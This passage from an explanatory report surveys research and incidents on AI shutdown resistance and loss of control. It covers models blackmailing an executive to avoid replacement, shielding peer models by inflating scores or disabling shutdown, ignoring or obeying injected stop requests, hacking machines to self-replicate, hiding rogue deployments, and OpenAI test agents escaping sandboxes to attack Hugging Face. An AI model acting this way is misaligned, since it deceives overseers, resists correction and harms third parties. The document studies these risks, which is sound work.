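Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, examined whether models would act against people, rather than interfere with a program as they had in Palisade's tests. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of monitoring email at a fictional company and let them send messages without approval. From the emails, each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

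In the main version, the model also had a goal that the company was abandoning, such as serving American interests. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Qwen3-235B in 9. Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small addition to its prompt raised its rate to 12%.

Anthropic then kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, changing the emails to say that the new model had the same priorities and performed better. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only from 96% to 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to zero. A model protecting its goal would have no reason to resist a replacement that would pursue the same goal just as well. GPT-4.1's results fit that explanation, but Claude Opus 4's don't. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes treated self-preservation as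 important in itself, sometimes doubted that the replacement really had the same goals, and sometimes hardly considered the replacement at all.

No model attempted blackmail when neither the threat nor the conflict was present. A direct instruction not to use personal information as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Anthropic concedes that the scenario was artificial. Its researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they closed off the harmless alternatives. The emails suggested, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody senior was available. The important facts also appeared close together, and the models may have used them because they seemed meant to be used. Anthropic knew of no case of such misbehavior in real use.

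Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real in about 107 and attempted blackmail in 59 of those. It stated that it was in a test in about 324 and attempted blackmail in 21 of those. This counts against the idea that the model attempted blackmail only because it treated the situation as an obvious fiction. But Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so the reasoning that led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

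Later work casts some doubt on how much the threat itself mattered. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports a Google DeepMind finding from March 2026 that scheming of this kind came largely from prompts stressing the importance of achieving the original goal. It dropped to almost nothing without such language, which businesses almost never use. The finding fits GPT-4.1's results well but does less to explain those of Claude Opus 4, which still attempted blackmail in most runs of the second version, where it had no assigned goal.

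### Models that protect other models

A company that can't watch every AI agent may ask one model to supervise another. The freight company might have one agent book trucks and a second decide whether the first is good enough to keep. In March 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported tests of how a supervising agent behaves when an honest assessment would lead to the other agent's shutdown.

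According to Kahn, all seven models in the experiment protected another model at significant rates, although their instructions didn't mention doing so. Some inflated the other model's scores, disabled the mechanism that would shut it down or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a record of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and argued that shutting down the other model would be unethical.

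Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and in an average of 31% with another model. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task, so the explanation in DeepMind's March paper doesn't obviously apply.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup and couldn't reproduce its own published figures either. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, but outsiders can't check. A measured rate for a hosted model may therefore go out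 of date even if the model's name stays the same.

The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI, so loyalty among AIs is an unlikely explanation. The models may be reluctant to cause what looks like harm to a colleague, which would still be a problem for anyone who relied on them to recommend shutdowns honestly.

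Greater capability didn't consistently increase the behaviour. Among five Qwen models of different sizes, the smaller ones generally protected others more. Extra reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2.

### Tests of current models

The largest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers took recordings of an agent at work, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what the model did next. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections, two based on standard programming tests and one on real developers' sessions with an AI. They inserted each of six requests at ten points in every recording and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

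An agent that receives a message telling it to stop can't always know whether it came from its operator or from a stranger who wants to disrupt its work. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to check a digital signature on the request. With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, the two programming collections, and in 1.4% of tests in the developers' sessions.

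They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which the request to stop was hidden in a file the agent was reading. An agent should ignore a hidden request of this kind, since anybody could have written it. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
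|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 looks resistant in the third column but perfectly obedient in the second. It was also hard to fool, so it may have failed to stop mostly because it was unsure who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when it should have, but it also stopped when it shouldn't have, like the agent in the first section that shut itself down for a stranger. Training a model only to stop more readily could make these wrongful stops more common.

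Doubts about the sender don't explain all the failures, since about 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

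Some of the failures were hardly resistance. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In most of the failures on the programming collections, the agent said nothing and kept issuing commands. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these failures.

These rates are much lower than the 88% to 95% that Palisade found in o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but Palisade had not told the models in those runs to allow the shutdown, whereas Biyani and colleagues mostly sent a direct order to stop. A fairer comparison is with Palisade's runs that included an explicit instruction. Grok 4 resisted in 72% of those, while Grok 4.6 never exceeded 7.3% on either programming collection, even without a signature check. Rates have probably fallen for leading models that receive a clear order, but it is uncertain by how much, and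 GPT-5 was already at 0% in Palisade's test with an instruction.

Anthropic's blackmail results also seem to have improved. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that the problem surfaced while Anthropic was training Claude 4, the first model family it had assessed for alignment during training.

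But newer models are also better at recognising those tests. Willison (2025) quotes the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic describes the model's testing. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test, and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative. A low score on such a test could mean that training had removed the behaviour, or only that the model had learned when to avoid it. Anthropic's follow-up found different problems in other simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to some code.

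More recent system cards assess misalignment in general, which is broader than shutdown resistance. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties." In a later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its general confidence therefore fell in a year when its models did better on the blackmail tests.

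### From a maths test to a catastrophe

People often cite these experiments as evidence that AI could become impossible to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which Thorstad published in June 2026, breaks that inference into three claims:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

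Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute the first two claims, and he accepts that Palisade's work gives them some support. He objects to inferring the third from the second. Resistance in some situations might be harmless or even desirable, and a system that won't abandon a maths test might still stop if people told it that it was about to kill everybody.

Thorstad illustrates this with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it until Thorstad speaks, and then would rather obey. Similarly, a model that has only been told that its computer will shut down hasn't yet been asked to allow it. Its behaviour at that point shows what it does by default, and may not show what it would do after an urgent order.

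Thorstad gives four reasons for thinking that Palisade's study offers little support for the third claim. The task involved no significant harm. It was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after an instruction to allow shutdown came from one model, Grok 4. And DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by making the instructions clearer.

The second reason is now much weaker, because researchers have found models interfering with shutdown, or ignoring orders to stop, on robots, in simulated companies and in recordings of real programming work. These results strengthen the first claim and, to a lesser extent, the second. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 until somebody told them not to. In the October 2026 tests, no model stopped every time in every scenario, although several came close.

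In an extreme version of Anthropic's scenario, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could stop help from coming. Seven of ten models did so in more than half of their runs. This suggests that high stakes for people wouldn't automatically make a model accept shutdown, though Anthropic calls the setup "extremely contrived" and an executive's death in a story is very far from human extinction.

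The evidence on clear instructions is mixed. Thorstad expects models to be more likely to comply with an urgent request if it gives good reasons. Of the six requests that Biyani and colleagues tried, a calm message that the requesting team had cancelled the task worked best in all three collections. An urgent message about an emergency elsewhere in the company was among the least effective on Terminal-Bench 2. Models that ignored it usually questioned whether it was genuine, and they could be just as suspicious of an order to stop during a real emergency.

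So Thorstad is right that the experiments don't establish the third claim. Any experiment would struggle to do so, because nobody can safely create the situation that claim describes. Palisade points to the same gap in its reply to DeepMind. Examples of resistance can show that a behaviour exists, but predicting when it will recur requires understanding what drives the models' behaviour and how training produced it. Without that understanding, good behaviour in a maths test is also poor evidence that a much more capable system would stop when told to.

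### Motive and deployment

In one September 2026 experiment, a small model chose between two words, KEEP and STOP, in a series of invented shutdown scenarios. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) counts KEEP as avoiding shutdown but cautions that choosing it doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive. The same caution applies to the more elaborate tests, because they record what a model does, and several causes could produce the same action.

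Researchers can narrow down the causes by changing one condition at a time. For example, DeepMind moved the shutdown to after the task, and the replication replaced the AI colleague with a human. Researchers have had less success identifying the causes that remain. Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models protect one another. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns copied from the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve other models.

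What models say about shutdown is also a poor guide to whether they would resist it. In questionnaires from 2023, larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed more aversion to shutdown. The trend may since have reversed, at least for Claude. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that newer models object much less to their own retirement than older ones did. Starlight, who opposes such retirements, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. They might also have learned to give the answers their developer prefers.

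Tests can be made more like ordinary use, but only to a limited extent. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to have come from a test. Transcripts from the programming collections scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1. Those based on developers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as reference transcripts from real use. But the researchers blocked the agents' commands on the programming collections, and a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that a process would have ended permanently. Their method also can't detect an agent that prevents the request from being sent, such as by persuading its operator that everything is fine.

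Evidence from real use is much scarcer. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October. A model assisting a researcher at the company read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging for something outside the instance to restart it, then dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

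Most employers would be pleased if an assistant prepared this well for an interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behaviour misaligned, but he warned that other kinds of misbehaviour could be more serious in a model that plans for its own shutdown.

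## Copies outside the developer's control: released weights and self-replication

The OpenAI assistant that prepared for its own shutdown was working inside the company, which could still have cut the power. A developer loses that option once a copy of the model weights is on somebody else's machine. The developer may have published the weights, somebody may have stolen or leaked them, or an AI agent may have copied them there. These cases differ in how many people have the weights and how many want to keep them.

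### Published weights

In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights. Runway gave no reason, but researchers at Stanford had found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset behind the model and had urged websites to stop distributing versions without added safeguards. By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years, and a mirror of Runway's page was soon available on Hugging Face under another name. Programs that fetched the weights from Runway's page stopped working until somebody changed the address in the code.

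Even a publisher that could trace most of the downloads couldn't undo the release, because any surviving copy can be duplicated. A drug company that recovers 95% of a bad batch has removed about 95% of the danger, but if 95% of the people who hold a model delete it, anyone who still wants it can get it from the other 5%.

Developers also can't patch weaknesses in weights they no longer host, as the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report adds that users can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. If a developer trained an open-weight model to accept shutdown, anyone who downloaded the weights could presumably undo that training too.

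Released weights mattered less when open-weight models were far behind closed ones. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated on 3 December that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January at four months on its own index of general ability.

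These are averages over many tests, and the gap may be wider for a particular ability. But a provider that withdraws a hosted model because of something dangerous it can do may have only a few months before people can download a comparable model that nobody can withdraw.

### The hardware a copy needs

Having the weights isn't enough to run them. If a model has *N* parameters (the learned numbers in the file) and stores each in *b* bits, the weights take up

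*N* × *b* / 8 bytes

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes (GB) when heavily compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Large models run on *accelerators*, specialised processors that often have 80 GB of memory each. Running one copy therefore takes at least seven accelerators, and more once it has to store the text it is working on.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly three times as large. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on IT之家, that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, but the server normally has to keep all of them loaded, so an instance needs at least 18 accelerators. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour. At that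 rate, running one copy on 18 accelerators all year would cost roughly $400,000 to $630,000.

This makes running copies much easier to find, because most groups of 18 accelerators are in data centres, where the operator knows who is paying and can see how heavily the machines are working. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that current models are so large that one spreading covertly would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

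Searching data centres would find running instances but could miss idle copies of the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fit on one ordinary hard disk, which someone could hide until people stopped looking. A government with enough cooperation from cloud companies might be able to shut down every running instance of such a model, but to recall the model it would also have to find every disk that holds a copy.

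Hardware does less to limit who can run copies of smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Nobody could list every computer able to run it. It is less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so scarce hardware gives the most protection against the strongest models. That protection shrinks as developers make small models more capable, and Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B could already copy itself between servers.

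### Stolen and leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights remained easy to find.

A spy who stole weights from a company's servers would be less likely to share them, so there might be only a few copies, which could be easier to deal with than a public release. But the developer might not know about the theft, and if a foreign government had the copies, neither the developer nor its government would have any authority over them.

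Developers can do more to prevent the theft of model weights than to reverse it. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but as of May 2026 it was unclear whether the company had done so. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

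The size of the file also helps protect the weights. Sending 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 13 days at 10 megabits per second, so a company that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding its weights has more time to notice a theft. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had introduced such limits. They would obstruct both a human thief and an AI agent trying to take its own weights.

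### Early tests of self-replication

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI systems to replicate themselves on the computer where they were running. They counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The system based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10, and neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt.

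The researchers chose both models because they were open-weight. An agent built on a hosted model can copy its own program to another computer, but the copy still has to send every request to the provider's servers. If the provider closes access, the original and the copy both stop.

In a larger study from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 replicated themselves at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

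OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested models that were stronger overall and reported little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspected that the software around the model partly explained the difference. In their tests, this software prompted the model to plan several steps ahead. A developer who tests a model with one set of software can therefore underestimate what it would do with another.

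Critics replied that the task was easy. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and the Fudan systems mostly had to copy files they already had access to, start some programs and correct errors. They didn't have to earn money, obtain a computer or evade anyone trying to stop them. The researchers also reported systems avoiding shutdown by copying themselves, but in the 2024 version a person had set the shutdown signal to trigger an instruction to replicate. The critics are right that these studies fall well short of an AI escaping on its own, but the studies did establish that a fairly weak model could do the copying.

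The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, covers more of what an escaped agent would need. It consists of 20 families of tasks in four areas:

- obtaining the model weights
- getting a copy running on new machines
- obtaining money or computing power
- keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control

The best of the seven models in the first tests had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9. The standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. An escaped agent might get ten attempts at opening a cloud account, but it would be less likely to get ten at avoiding an alarm.

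The models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed an identity check of the kind banks use, though the institute expected better image generation to help later models with this. The tested models also struggled to get past realistic protections on the weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

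RepliBench tests the steps of self-replication separately, so success on all of them wouldn't prove that a model could complete the whole sequence. Failure is better evidence, since a model that can't do a necessary step probably can't replicate. But failure doesn't always show inability, because some models refused to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started.

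Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. *SOCK* (2025), another set of self-replication tests, also found that models struggled to persist, partly because they lost track of earlier information.

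### Breaking into another machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported the first test in which models both broke into a computer and installed a working copy of a model there. The researchers had built the target computer with a deliberate weakness. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Got a working copy running |
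|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Even the oldest Claude model took control of the target every time, which suggests that the target was easy. All of the improvement between the Claude models therefore came after the break-in. OpenAI's models improved too, from a 0% success rate for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

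Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their weights, so the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it can set up another model on a machine it has taken over. To copy itself, it would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, and in some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face.

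GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 62%. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall from 33% to 15% and from 19% to 7%, respectively. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the owner of an open-weight model can remove them with further training.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make more copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second machine and 6% on a third. With one attempt at each machine, it would copy itself to all three about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), but a copy that fails can try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

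According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that the world was approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI." The article also quotes a critic who compared the test environments to "soft jelly." Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the work more as a preview of AI hacking tools than as a case of AI escaping control.

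Air and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their targets had none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Few servers on the internet have enough accelerators to run the models, and the researchers expect that finding ones an agent can reach and break into would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They didn't test that step. They also didn't have anyone try to remove the copies, so the experiment provides no evidence about how long a copy would survive.

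The experiment makes one of RepliBench's results less reassuring. An agent that can't pass an identity check will have trouble renting a server, but it wouldn't need to pass one if it took over somebody else's.

None of this shows that a model would try to spread without being told to. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, though other researchers have produced attempts under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus had been trained on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests. It took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without such documents. The model's inclinations matter less if a criminal or a government deliberately launches the agent, since a person then supplies the motive.

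As these abilities have grown, Anthropic and OpenAI have given them less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once listed autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

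An agent working inside an AI company has advantages over Palisade's agents because it is already on the company's network, close to the weights and to thousands of accelerators. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assesses whether such agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them.

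METR concluded that agents in those four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or made one survive "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down."

When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. An agent might take extra computing power for the same reason. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

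An agent with an employee's permissions would need only a few successful steps to start a deployment, but keeping it going would be much harder. 80,000 Hours explains that the agent would have to maintain its access, coordinate its copies and keep suspicious traces out of billing records and network logs without making one serious mistake. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through 50 steps without an error only about 8% of the time.

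Agents were also poor at judging which evasion plans would work. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue AI and wrote 32 plans for evading the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. The researcher estimated that if an agent did anything substantial, Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

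The companies had some influence over what METR published. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have withdrawn without public notice, and each company could redact non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions.

A larger limitation is the assumption that the company makes a determined effort. Staff with full control of the servers may still not understand what is happening on them, as at Knight Capital. A company that depended on its agents might also hesitate to stop all of them to catch a few.

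METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026 but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. METR's president discussed the July escape of OpenAI's test agents in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

The closest thing to an update covers only Anthropic and relies on the company's internal report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against people's wishes was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. If they are right, the risk could rise with each more capable model.

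### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are in circulation and people remove each one with 99.9% reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance of removing them all is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

So a recall that works 999 times out of 1,000 still leaves at least one copy 63% of the time. The chance of complete removal depends heavily on both numbers:

| Reliability for each copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
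|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have a 95% chance of removing all 1,000 copies, people would need about a 99.995% chance of removing each one, far above the repair rate in car recalls.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 1,000 copies were split equally among ten data centres, and each data centre removed either all 100 of its copies or none, the same 99.9% reliability at each data centre would give a 99% chance of complete removal. But any failure would leave at least 100 copies, so the average number left would still be one.

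The assumption matters even more for a second search. If copies were missed purely by chance, a second search would remove 99.9% of those that remained, and the chance of complete removal would rise from 37% to 99.9%. But the copies that survive the first search are likely to be on disks nobody knows about or in countries that won't cooperate, and the second search would probably miss them for the same reason.

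All this assumes that nobody makes new copies during the search. If copies can reproduce, the important number is *R*, the average number of successors each one makes before somebody removes it:

*R* = *s* × *D*

If a copy makes *s* successors per day and people take an average of *D* days to find and remove it, it makes an average of *R* = *sD* successors. If *R* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last until the copies die out. The total, including the originals, is the starting number times 1/(1 − *R*). For 1,000 original copies, that is 2,000 if *R* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1.5, the tenth generation has about 58,000 copies, and people removing them at the same pace will never catch up unless the copies run out of machines.

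Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. If removal also took ten days on average, *R* would stay below 1 only if a copy made fewer than one successor in that time. In their tests, one round of copying took 30 to 60 minutes. An agent that tried once an hour and succeeded 6% of the time, the lowest rate in the chain of three machines, would make about 1.4 successors a day, so *R* would be about 14. People would have to remove each copy within about 17 hours to bring *R* below 1.

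That calculation assumes an unlimited supply of poorly defended servers with the right hardware. There are few such servers today, which lowers *s* far more than the models' mistakes do. People can also lower *s* by repairing weak servers, or lower *D* by watching for large transfers and unexpected use of accelerators. Both signals are hard to interpret, because AI companies move large models between servers every day. In an emergency, people could take more drastic steps, such as disconnecting parts of the network.

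The copies might not evolve. Hintze points out that copying a weights file produces an exact duplicate, so natural selection has no variation to work on. A large model could introduce variation by training a successor on its own output, but Hintze found that this would take billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, which is currently impractical. A countermeasure that exploited a flaw in one copy's weights should therefore work on all of them. The copies could still behave differently, because an agent can change its plan without changing its weights. In Palisade's tests, the same model transferred files and set up its copies in different ways from one run to the next, which would make the copies harder to detect by searching for a single pattern.

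People can keep *R* above 1 even for a model that never copies itself. They can download each public copy of an open-weight model any number of times before somebody takes it down, and then share their own copies. By the time Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, users had already copied the model.

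## The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of the sandboxes where the company was testing them and hacked into Hugging Face. The models all ran on servers OpenAI controlled, so nobody had to look for copies elsewhere. Even so, the company did not begin stopping its test runs until 68 days after one agent sent the others the first unauthorised message.

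The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much its models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

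OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

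### Two months of warning signs

The first message came during training on 12 May, two months before the attack. An agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents came across notes like this and added their own, which turned the service into a message board.

| Date (2026) | Days since first message | Event |
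|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent leaves the first note |
| 26 May | 14 | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | 46 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | 53–55 | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
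| 8 July | 57 | Agents are back on the internet and exchanging messages |
| 11–13 July | 60–62 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | 68 | Another alert; OpenAI begins stopping test runs |
| 23 July | 72 | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | 78 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

Wiener worried that people would learn too late when to turn a machine off. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to agents using the package service as a message board. They could have stopped the run but decided they didn't need to. The company acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner, and that the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

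In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

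Hugging Face also stopped the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face four days later, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A week after the cutoff, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

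### Why the repair in early July failed

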